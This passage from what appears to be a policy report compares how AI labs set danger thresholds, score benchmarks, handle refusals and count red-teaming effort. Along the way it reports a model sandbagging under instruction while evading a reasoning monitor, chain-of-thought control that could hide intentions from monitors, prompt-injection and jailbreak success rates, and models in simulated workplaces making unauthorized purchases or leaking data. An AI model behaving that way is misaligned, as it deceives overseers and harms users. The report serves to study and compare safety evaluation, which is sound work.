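The evidence for the first condition is therefore strong on autonomy and weaker on breadth. OpenAI's experts reported full success against one browser and one operating system, and it isn't obvious that this amounts to "many" hardened systems. Irregular's results cover more kinds of system, but not fully hardened ones. OpenAI's framework doesn't define "many" or "hardened", so a stricter lab could have chosen High based on the same evidence. OpenAI's reading still seems sensible, because a model that can break into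 a current browser without expert guidance is dangerous whether or not it can break into other products.

### What other labs would have called it

Astra would probably have reached the critical level for cyberattacks under Google DeepMind's framework. To decide, someone would have had to estimate how much more damage attackers could do with Astra than without generative AI, and judge whether the difference was severe. The browser test doesn't measure this directly. Sol might have reached the same level, because Google DeepMind has only one cyber threshold. If so, both models would have had the same rating under Google DeepMind's framework, even though OpenAI rated Sol High and Astra Critical.

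The consequences would have differed too. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against Critical abilities while a model is in development, and calls for a halt until the company has specified those safeguards. In August OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, but let other work continue. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only when it releases a model outside the company, although it also recommends a level of protection for the model's weights.

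Under Anthropic's policy, the same evidence would not have led to a cyber rating. The company might have used it to assess misaligned models or to decide which customers get access. A "Critical" rating in OpenAI's card and the lack of an equivalent for Mythos therefore don't show that Mythos is worse at hacking.

Meta's test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. On a strict reading, the result could depend on what was already on the market. If two labs released equally capable hacking models a month apart, the first might meet the test and the second might not.

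Whether a model crosses a benchmark-based threshold can depend on which benchmark the lab uses. If a lab set its limit at 50%, Astra would be far above it on ExploitBench but below it on Irregular's 226 challenges, of which it solved 38%.

OpenAI's framework has no level above Critical, which creates a problem under the EU's Code of Practice. According to the text quoted by METR, signatories, including OpenAI, must define measurable tiers of risk, at least one of which the model hasn't reached. The 2025 framework has no cyberattack tier that Astra hasn't reached, so OpenAI would need to define one in its rewritten framework or in a separate document. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

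### Automation of AI research

Labs worry about models that can do AI research because progress might then become too fast for people to make the results safe. The thresholds for this ability contain more numbers than the others, but the labs measure different quantities.

| Lab and level | Who or what the model assists or replaces | How much | Compared with | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every OpenAI researcher gets help | As much as from a very capable mid-career research engineer | Researchers in 2024 | Not in the threshold itself |
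| OpenAI, Critical | Researchers in general | A "superhuman" research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time, sustained for several months | Progress in 2024 | Not in the threshold itself |
| Anthropic | All of its research scientists and engineers, or no particular group | Full replacement at up to five times the cost, or a doubled rate of progress that automation plausibly explains | Staff costs, or both the expected rate and the fastest extended rate without much AI help | Possible threats to international security or the balance of power |
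| Google DeepMind, acceleration | No particular group | "Substantially accelerating" progress | "Historical rates" | Severe, but not in the threshold itself |
| Google DeepMind, automation | "Any team" at Google working to improve AI | Full automation at roughly comparable cost | The team's cost | Severe, but not in the threshold itself |
| Meta, xAI | No such threat listed by METR | | | |

Suppose an advance that took 20 weeks in 2024 now takes 8, so progress is 2.5 times as fast. That is enough for the doubling in Anthropic's definition, if 2024 is also a fair baseline for Anthropic and automation plausibly explains much of the change. It doesn't meet OpenAI's numerical test for Critical, which would require the advance to take 4 weeks. Google DeepMind might or might not consider the acceleration substantial.

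A doubling in Anthropic's sense means making two years' progress in one, which is a larger gain than it may sound because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and better methods together produce a ninefold gain in a normal year, so a lab would need an 81-fold gain in one year to double its rate. Doubling each researcher's output might achieve much less, since research also depends on computing power and other inputs that AI help doesn't double.

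The labs' thresholds also differ on cost. If an AI system did the work of a $500,000-a-year researcher for $2 million, Anthropic would count it as competitive, since its limit is five times the human cost. Google DeepMind probably wouldn't consider the two costs "approximately comparable". On the other hand, Anthropic's full-replacement test covers its entire research and engineering staff, while Google DeepMind's wording is "any team". That could mean every team, which is nearly as demanding, or at least one team, which is much easier to satisfy.

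Some of these thresholds depend on the lab as well as the model. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies to a model that the company has already used to speed up its research, so an equally capable model that nobody had used for research wouldn't qualify. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds refer to their own staff, and the same model might add much less at a lab with excellent engineers than at one with weaker engineers.

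OpenAI decided that Astra was below High in this area. The threshold concerns a model's effect on OpenAI's researchers, but the evidence in Astra's card is scores on research tasks. Astra fixed about 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High ability. Readers can't tell from a task score how much more work OpenAI's researchers get done with Astra. Google DeepMind allows its assessors to consider the company's actual research progress as well as tests, which is closer to what its threshold describes.

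The labs also differ on dangers outside these three areas. Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 because it didn't fit its framework's definition of severe harm. Google DeepMind includes nuclear and radiological weapons in its thresholds, OpenAI treats them as a research topic, and Anthropic's current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, and Google DeepMind has a tracked level for models able to evade basic oversight. OpenAI lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards, as research topics without High or Critical levels.

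### From a test result to a determination

A determination is a lab's formal judgement that a model has or hasn't reached a capability threshold. At OpenAI, staff first run automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score the company chose beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The results go to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the capability threshold, or ask for more evidence, such as laboratory studies or expert testing. The group weighs all the evidence, so a score above the indicative threshold isn't enough to decide the outcome. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

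OpenAI used a different method for each of its three determinations on Astra. It concluded that the model had met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, relying heavily on what experts saw it do. The card gives no cut-off score for Critical on the cyber benchmarks. OpenAI also found that Astra hadn't reached the High threshold for AI research.

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution. Astra scored above the indicative thresholds on three of four tests, one of them only after OpenAI counted refused questions as correct. OpenAI suspects that two of those three tests have become too easy to be informative, and says laboratory studies could still change the conclusion. It decided against Critical because Astra fell short on all four tests for that level. OpenAI calls the cut-offs for those tests preliminary, and a survey of 14 outside experts helped it set three of them. The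 "High" rating in biology therefore means that OpenAI thought it safer to assume the ability, unlike the "Critical" rating in cybersecurity, which it gave because it believed the ability was there.

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds sound like OpenAI's indicative thresholds but serve a different purpose. The company sets them slightly below a critical level, to warn that a model might reach that level before the next full assessment. When a model passes an alert threshold, the company investigates how close it is to the critical level. If the model is still far from it and the risk is acceptable, the company may raise the alert threshold. Saying that a Google model had passed an alert threshold would therefore be a weaker claim than saying that an OpenAI model had passed an indicative one.

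Anthropic doesn't fix its tests in advance. Its specialists write an analysis, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer approve it. Anthropic has taken a precautionary stance on known weapons, similar to OpenAI's on biology, but has been less ready to do so on AI research. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

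The choice between ruling in and ruling out can affect a lab's ratings more than the evidence does. Suppose two labs each have ten models, and each model has a 30% chance of having crossed the threshold for High. Lab A rates a model High only if it thinks the model has more likely than not crossed. Lab B rates a model High unless it thinks the chance is below 10%. Lab A then rates no models High and Lab B rates all ten High, although on average three models at each lab have crossed. A reader who took the ratings at face value would think that Lab B's models were far more dangerous.

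The precaution can also change what a lab does before it reaches a conclusion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools after 7 August, while Critical was still only a possibility. A lab with the same threshold that waited for proof might have applied the same safeguards weeks later.

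### What counts as a catastrophe

The thresholds are meant to prevent harms of very different sizes. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's figures are about 40 times higher for casualties and 200 times higher for economic damage.

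A chemical attack that killed 400 people or a cyberattack that cost $30 billion would exceed SB 53's figures but fall below OpenAI's. Neither would be likely to count as catastrophic in what Anthropic calls the term's plain meaning. Google DeepMind gives no figures for "severe" or "significant", so readers can't tell whether either attack would meet its threshold. SB 53 doesn't remove these differences, because it leaves large developers to write their own thresholds.

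OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get enough attention, and that its other safety measures address smaller harms. But it doesn't always apply that bar. Astra's system card lists an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences" as a catastrophic scenario. An attack costing $5 billion would fit that description but fall far below the framework's definition of severe harm.

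Google DeepMind's phrase "additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous because "severe" could describe either the attack or the increase in expected harm. Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1% to 1.5%. The attack would surely be severe, but the additional expected harm is 0.5% of 10,000, or 50 deaths a year, which a lab might not consider severe. The two readings could therefore lead to opposite determinations about the same model.

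### Why the labs leave so much open

The labs' main argument against setting numerical thresholds is that nobody yet knows which tests will matter. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It prefers to require a strong argument for safety, whatever form the evidence takes. Google DeepMind says the science of assessing these risks is still developing and some judgements will be subjective. Microsoft similarly defends its qualitative thresholds as more flexible across different models and uses.

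OpenAI's experience supports defining capability thresholds without fixed test scores. By the time it tested Astra, it had retired two of its tests for High cyber capability because models had become too good at them. It had also retired a biology test for Critical capability after noticing that some earlier versions of the model had worked out, from the name of a setting, that each question had exactly one right answer. If the 2025 framework had defined either level by a score on one of these tests, the threshold would be precise, but reaching it would now mean very little.

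The argument is weaker for the other parts of a threshold. A baseline year or a number of deaths doesn't become obsolete when a test gets too easy. OpenAI has already published both, and Anthropic has put a number on the cost at which AI counts as a substitute for its researchers. Google DeepMind could define "severe" without committing to a particular test. Two labs that shared a definition might still disagree, because estimating deaths involves a lot of guesswork about attackers and defences, but readers would know that the labs were estimating the same thing.

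Anthropic acknowledges that flexibility has a drawback, because one company's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. It would prefer that third parties decide whether each developer's safety argument is good enough, under national rules that countries try to harmonize. Until that happens, each lab writes its own threshold, chooses the evidence and decides whether its model has crossed it.

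## Why can the same test give different scores at different labs?

Labs that worry about the same danger often use the same test, but using the same test means little more than taking questions from the same source. Each lab still decides how the model must answer, which tools it gets, how many attempts count and what to do when it refuses. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the difference between two rival models' scores.

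### One virology test, several scores

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks. The version OpenAI now uses has 322 questions about things that go wrong in virology laboratories. Virologists who have PhDs or are working towards them wrote and reviewed the questions. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. In the form SecureBio recommends, the model gets credit only if it chooses every true statement and no false ones. In an easier form, the model has to choose a single correct answer.

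*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the results that three labs reported on versions of this test in spring 2025. Anthropic used the harder form for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind used the single-answer form, with a slightly different set of questions. OpenAI's o1 and its newer o3 both scored 59% on that form, but when SecureBio later gave both models the harder form, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

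The harder form, which asks for every true statement instead of a single answer, separates models better because it reduces lucky guesses and magnifies small differences in knowledge. On a question with six statements, a random guess is right one time in six if the test asks for a single answer, but only one time in 64 if it asks which statements are true. A model that judges each statement correctly 84% of the time, with independent errors, gets all six right 35% of the time (0.84^6). At 87% per statement, it gets all six right 43% of the time, a gain of eight points.

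Reed and colleagues suggest that the models tied on the easier form because scores on it may have reached their ceiling. A ceiling at 59% would be surprising, unless many of the remaining questions were flawed or too hard for both models. The two sets of questions also differed slightly, so the format may not account for the whole nine-point gap. Still, anyone who relied on OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, which was probably wrong.

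OpenAI has since switched to the harder form, and its GPT-6 Astra model scored 55.78%. Anthropic reported 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Both companies compare their models with the same 36 virology experts but use different thresholds. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. A score of 27% would therefore be notable at Anthropic but below OpenAI's threshold. Both companies' latest models score far above both thresholds, so the difference matters mainly for weaker models.

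Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no human scores for its biology and chemistry tests. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. But the virology comparison favours Gemini, because the experts took a harder form of the test. The study notes this under its chart.

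Labs also use different parts of the same test, as they did in their 2025 reports with LAB-Bench, a collection of biology research questions from the non-profit FutureHouse. Google DeepMind used three parts, and Anthropic used the same three plus one on interpreting figures. OpenAI used only ProtocolQA, the part about fixing laboratory protocols, and replaced its multiple-choice questions with ones the model had to answer in its own words. OpenAI explained this change clearly, so readers could at least tell that its score was for a harder test.

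### Attempts, tools and graders

A test score can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. On ExploitBench, the browser-hacking test on which Astra scored 100%, OpenAI gives the model five attempts at each flaw and credits everything it achieves in any of them. Suppose a model fully exploits a flaw in 30% of its attempts. Over five independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. A lab that averaged the attempts would report 30%. The 83% figure is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, while the 30% figure shows how reliable the model is.

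Reasoning effort, the amount of computing a model uses to think before it answers, has a similar effect. The VCT update that reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5 let Anthropic use the thinking and effort settings of newer models. But on ExploitBench, Astra got full marks even at the lowest effort OpenAI tried. Once a model has a perfect score, extra effort can't raise it, and the test can't distinguish that model from a stronger one.

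Tools and background data can change what a test measures. Both OpenAI and Anthropic use tasks from the company Dyno Therapeutics in which a model predicts how well altered versions of a virus shell will assemble. At OpenAI, the model gets 5,000 examples with known results, a Python environment and web search, then makes predictions for 1,100 new sequences. Astra scored 0.528, where 1 is a perfect ranking, and a simple method based on a freely available protein model scored 0.288. A lab that gave its model only the new sequences would be testing what the model already knew about viruses, while OpenAI's version also rewards skill at data analysis. Readers would need to know that both labs provided the same data and tools before comparing their scores.

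A test's grader can also make mistakes. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in the software that browsers use to run JavaScript. OpenAI used the test's public grader for GPT-5.6 Sol's system card but later found that the grader couldn't reliably tell whether a model had found the intended flaw. For Astra's card, OpenAI added an AI agent that checks the model's work. OpenAI also suggested this improvement to the test's maintainers. Until every lab uses the new grader, SEC-bench Pro scores from different labs may differ partly because they were graded differently.

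A lab may also adjust the scores after grading. HealthBench, a public test of medical answers, tends to reward long ones, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. GPT-5.5 led Sol by 58.4 to 55.6 before the adjustment but trailed it by 56.5 to 57.0 afterwards. OpenAI publishes both scores, so readers can compare either with another lab's results. If it had published only the adjusted scores, a lab with unadjusted ones might have seemed ahead when it was behind.

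### What to do with a refusal

When a model refuses to answer a question about dangerous biology, the lab has to decide how to score the refusal. For Astra, that decision determined the result of one test.

The test has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn only in a laboratory or from others in the field. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, and refused or only partly answered another 16 for safety reasons. OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, which gave a refusal-adjusted score of 54, or 90%. Its indicative threshold was 80%, or 48 correct answers, so Astra met it only after the adjustment.

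A lab could also leave out the refused questions, which would give Astra 38 correct answers out of 44, or 86%. The table shows how each rule affects scores on the four tests that OpenAI uses for its High threshold in biology. OpenAI published the scores that count refusals as wrong and the scores that count them as right. The scores that leave refusals out are calculated from those two, assuming that a refusal earned no credit in the raw score.

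| Test | Questions | Indicative threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 322 | 31% | 55.78% | 60% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 54% | 41.36% | 43% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | 63.33% | 86% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57% | 63.46% |

Only the tacit knowledge result depends on the rule. To reach the threshold, Astra would have needed correct answers to at least 10 of the 16 questions it avoided. That seems likely if it would have been as accurate on those as on the questions it answered. But if it had guessed, it would have got about 4 right and scored 70% overall. The questions a model refuses may well be unusual, since it refuses them because of their content.

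The thresholds also come from different kinds of human score. For the other three tests, OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of expert scores. For tacit knowledge, it uses the share of questions on which the experts' most common answer is right, which is usually higher than the average expert's score. If five experts each know 60% of the answers, independently, a majority will be right about 68% of the time. The samples can also be small. Only 12 experts took TroubleshootingBench, so its 80th percentile depends on the scores of two or three people.

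Counting refusals as correct makes a more cautious model appear more capable. Suppose two models know 60% of the answers, but one refuses 10% of the questions and the other refuses 30%, regardless of what they know. If refusals count as correct, the models score 64% and 72%. Counting them as wrong makes the cautious model look less capable, with scores of 54% and 42%. Leaving them out gives 60% for both. OpenAI noticed the effect of counting refusals as correct with Astra, which refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and attributed the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

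SecureBio leaves out refusals when it calculates scores, and it reported 57.8% for a pre-release version of Astra on the VCT. Calculated the same way, OpenAI's own results come to about 60%. The remaining gap of about two points has no obvious single cause, because OpenAI and SecureBio may have tested different versions of the model or used different settings.

Anthropic mostly avoids the problem by testing a model that rarely refuses. It took several of Mythos 5.1's scores on known biological weapons from an earlier helpful-only version, but used the final version for its automated tests on new weapons. Testing the earlier version measures knowledge more directly, but in a slightly different model. Anthropic's system card is also inconsistent about which version it tested. The summary attributes all the results to the final version, while the passage on methods describes the use of the earlier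 one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) noted that Anthropic had run its final rounds of safety tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

OpenAI also uses helpful-only models, but only for its Critical tests in biology, and they don't always score higher than the main version. On a task about predicting how mutations change a human protein, the main version of Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. OpenAI uses the higher score for this task. On a task about which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, the helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the main version 0.42. Training that removes refusals may also change other abilities, so a helpful-only version's score isn't necessarily the best the model can achieve.

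Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, describes OpenAI's adjustment as a choice to risk crediting a model with an ability it lacks rather than risk missing one it has. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible but objects that the card doesn't distinguish it from a technical decision. The objection would be stronger if OpenAI had published only the adjusted scores. But OpenAI describes those as a conservative upper bound and also gives the raw scores, which readers who prefer the opposite error can use.

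None of these methods helps if a model deliberately gives wrong answers, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions on which it had sandbagged. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it sandbags on its own. But deliberate mistakes are harder to spot and adjust for than refusals because they look like ignorance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate section on sandbagging in its assessment of weapons risks.

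### How much do the labs explain?

These differences matter less when labs describe their methods fully, because readers can then allow for them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for these descriptions. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", and the first version covers question-and-answer tests and similar benchmarks in biology and chemistry. Twenty-three experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies advised on the standard.

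The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

- how the test relates to a threat;
- how its makers built it and how the lab graded it;
- how the lab elicited the model's abilities;
- how the model performed;
- how humans or another baseline performed;
- how the lab interpreted the results.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic graders, so no test has to meet all 28. The standard doesn't tell labs which methods to use. If one lab used the single-answer form of the VCT and another used the harder form, their scores wouldn't be comparable even if both labs reported the test perfectly, but readers would know why.

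Reed and colleagues, who had all helped to write the standard, used it to assess the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because these reports were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two of the three researchers independently rated each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote down their reasons. For Gemini, only one researcher made the initial ratings. A partial rating required every item on a minimum list, and a full rating also required most or all of a longer list. The three then met to settle disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and sent the results to the companies for comment.

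The researchers counted how many criteria each lab met for each test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to ProtocolQA but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Combining the best practices from all the reports would at least partly meet 16 of 23 criteria, 8 of them fully, so the labs could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices. For example, Google DeepMind was the only lab to give confidence intervals for its virology score, but it left out the human scores that the other two gave.

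No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three: an example question from the test, full details of elicitation, and a statement of what evidence would have changed the lab's conclusion. They suggest a lab could remove sensitive details from an example question, or show the full elicitation methods to an outside organization that would confirm they were sound.

The study covered three reports from a single spring. It acknowledges that reasonable people would probably disagree with some of its ratings, and it describes reporting as improving over time. Astra's 2026 card partly supports this. For the VCT, OpenAI gives the number of questions, the scoring rule, the number of experts, the threshold, and scores with and without refusals. It is much vaguer about elicitation, writing that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting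 where relevant". Scaffolding is the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Two labs could both accurately describe their methods this way even if one had put in far more effort than the other.

Labs also don't make clear what results would change their conclusions. In November 2026, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached its threshold for help with new weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have changed it. In one exercise, graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the plans teams had made with it, compared with 8.4 days for plans made with Opus 5.5. Without a stated limit, readers can't tell whether a result of 30 days would have changed the decision.

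### Tests of behaviour

Comparisons are harder for tests of how a model behaves, such as whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals). Labs write many of these tests themselves, often using their own models' past failures. OpenAI built its main set of challenging conversations around cases its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. A reply passes if it complies with OpenAI's policies. If another lab built a set in the same way, it would collect different failures and judge replies by different policies. Even if both labs reported scores of 90%, readers could tell almost nothing about which model was safer.

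OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has the same limitation. Attacker models wrote the prompts to break earlier GPT models, so those GPT models naturally do worse on them than Astra does. To check that Astra hadn't simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used to create training data. That is a sensible precaution for comparing Astra with its predecessors, but it wouldn't make the set a fair test of Claude or Gemini, which might resist attacks designed for GPT models and fail against others.

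Even two tests of the same model can give very different impressions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. On OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted these attacks 99.79% of the time. The security company Gray Swan ran a different test and estimated that attackers would succeed in 8.5% of scenarios if they had 15 attempts at each. Much of the gap could come from the number of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed 1 − 0.994^15 = 8.6% of the time. Two labs with equally robust models could therefore report failure rates of 0.6% and 8.6% if one measured single attempts and the other allowed 15.

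Safeguards can also change how large the difference between two models looks. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplaces where they might make unauthorized purchases or leak data. Without instructions on when to ask the user for approval, Sol caused such harm in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With those instructions, which are included by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol was more than five times as likely as Astra to cause harm without the instructions, but less than three times as likely with them. The comparison with instructions is more useful to a customer, although the one without them better reflects what the models learned in training.

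Two testers can report different scores for a behaviour they call by the same name. OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute both measured "CoT controllability", which is how well a model can follow instructions about the wording of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A high score is worrying because the model may be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. The institute found that Astra followed the instructions in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. OpenAI's figures were 60.9% and 16.1%, for reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Both testers found that control is harder over longer reasoning, so different lengths may explain part of the gap. They agreed that Astra was much better than Sol, but a reader who took one model's score from each tester could badly misjudge the difference.

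Safeguards outside the model are no easier to compare. According to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them across models. The time human attackers spend on them also complicates comparison.

### What readers can still infer

Readers can still draw some conclusions from scores on the two forms of the VCT. For example, if one model scored 50% on the harder form and another scored 50% on the single-answer form, the first would very probably be better at virology.

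When it isn't clear whether a difference in method raises or lowers scores, giving a range can help. Astra's VCT score is between 56% and 63%, depending on how OpenAI treats refusals, and Mythos 5.1's score of 58% falls within that range. These results don't show which model knows more virology, but however refusals are treated, both models score more than twice the expert average of 22% on this test. That probably matters more for safety than which model is slightly ahead.

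A high score is generally better evidence of what a model can do than a low one. A success shows that the model has the ability, unless it had seen the answers or found a way to cheat, while a failure may only mean that the lab tested it badly. In one of the tests that OpenAI is retiring, a model has to find the one protein in a group of five that binds to a target. Astra scored 0.0%, down from 7.6% for Sol, though picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. But the models weren't supposed to know that exactly one protein was correct, so the zero may reflect Astra's approach to answering more than its knowledge of proteins.

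Comparisons within a single test run are usually more reliable than comparisons between documents. OpenAI ran Astra and Sol through the same workplace simulations, so their results can be compared with each other even if the absolute rates don't carry over to real offices. An outside tester can run the same tests on models from several companies. In April 2026, SecureBio used its own tests to compare two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with leading rival models, and found GPT-5.5 at or near the top on biological knowledge. OpenAI had turned off its biology filters for those versions, so readers would need to check that the rivals' filters were off too.

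## What does an hour of red-teaming measure?

Labs also test whether their safeguards hold up against people trying to break them. If those people find nothing, it matters how hard they tried, so labs sometimes publish the number of hours or attempts their red-teaming involved. These figures are hard to compare because an hour of red-teaming might be a biologist trying to get weapons advice out of a model, a security expert rating which of two answers is safer, or a program sending thousands of prompts.

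### The published figures

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 outside testers and experts. Their work covered violent attacks, biological weapons, prompt injection and jailbreaks that reliably evade the safeguards. Some used an internal test platform, while others tested ChatGPT or the API, the interface that software developers use.

In February 2025, Anthropic held a contest to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with a model and block dangerous ones. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, each requiring an answer to a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The top prize was for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that worked on every level. HackerOne counted 339 participants and more than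 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams won money, but only one had a clearly universal jailbreak.

According to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), people spent over 3,700 hours red-teaming the classifiers and found only one fully successful attack, though an automated attack has since succeeded too. If those hours come from the contest, participants averaged about 11 hours each.

One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours of computing time. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one AI chip. Four private firms also attacked Astra's safeguards, but OpenAI doesn't say how long they spent.

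| Test | Testers | Effort | Access and safeguards | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, biology | 19 people with PhDs in biology | About 380 hours in 10 days | API, with a prototype monitor on | Information useful for bioweapons | 46 reports, 3 with practical detail |
| GPT-5, FAR.AI | A research non-profit | 80 hours in a week | API | Good-quality dangerous answers that evade every safeguard | None, but several partial weaknesses |
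| GPT-5, Gray Swan | Users of its red-teaming platform | 28,367 attempts | OpenAI checked a sample against its monitor afterwards | High scores on ten bioweapons rubrics | 277 good reports |
| GPT-5, prompt injection | Two outside groups | Two weeks | ChatGPT connected to other services | Weaknesses in the whole system | 47 findings, 10 of them notable |
| GPT-5, Microsoft | Over 70 experts, plus software | Several weeks, nearly a million conversations | Several versions of the model | Harmful answers in 18 areas | As safe as o3 or safer in most areas |
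| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, contest | 339 participants | Over 300,000 chat interactions in eight days | Demo version with classifiers on | Answers on all eight levels | One universal jailbreak, one borderline |
| GPT-6 Astra, outside firms | Four firms | No hours given | API that showed which safeguard had blocked them | Forbidden help without much loss of ability | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, automated | Software | 200,000 GPU-hours for one part | Could see the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies | Jailbreaks that work across many tasks | Some new ones, which OpenAI then addressed |

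### What one total hides

The 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5 average 12.5 hours per tester. Ten specialists working 500 hours each would produce the same total, but that would be a very different test. The table gives separate hour counts for only two campaigns, which add up to 460 hours, at most about 9% of the total.

The hours also went into different kinds of work. In one campaign, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement questioned GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5 the safer model 65% of the time. This helps compare the two models, but an hour spent rating answers is different from an hour spent trying to break through a safeguard.

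It isn't always clear whether testers logged their time. OpenAI reports a total of about 380 hours for the biology campaign, which is exactly 20 hours for each of the 19 testers. The figure could therefore be the time OpenAI hired them for rather than the time they worked.

In the same campaign, the number of hours per find depends heavily on what counts as a find. OpenAI calculated that each of the 46 reports took about 8.2 hours. Most of them included some forbidden content, but OpenAI considered only three specific and actionable enough to be of practical use for a weapon. Counting only those three raises the figure to 127 hours per find. OpenAI also said its monitor would have blocked all three, so there were no finds if a find must also get past the monitor.

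Separate reports may also describe the same weakness. The 19 biologists shared their work in a chat channel and built on one another's discoveries. Gray Swan's 277 reports came to one for every 102 attempts, but they fell into six distinct groups. A lab that counted groups would report one group for every 4,700 attempts.

### What does it prove if nobody finds anything?

Suppose testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and each find is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then e^(−*rT*). If *r* is high, a long run without a find would be very unlikely. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of finding nothing falls to 5%:

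e^(−*rT*) = 0.05, so *r* = ln(20)/*T* ≈ 3/*T*.

If testers found no jailbreaks in 3,000 hours, a lab could say with 95% confidence that they would find at most one per 1,000 hours on average. If they found one in *T* hours, the upper bound would be about 4.7/*T* jailbreaks per hour, so one jailbreak in 3,700 hours gives a bound of one per 780 hours.

These bounds are less reassuring than they sound. At a rate of one jailbreak found per 1,000 hours, 50 attackers who each spent 20 hours would have a 63% chance of finding at least one between them. If they posted it online, other people could use it without having to search.

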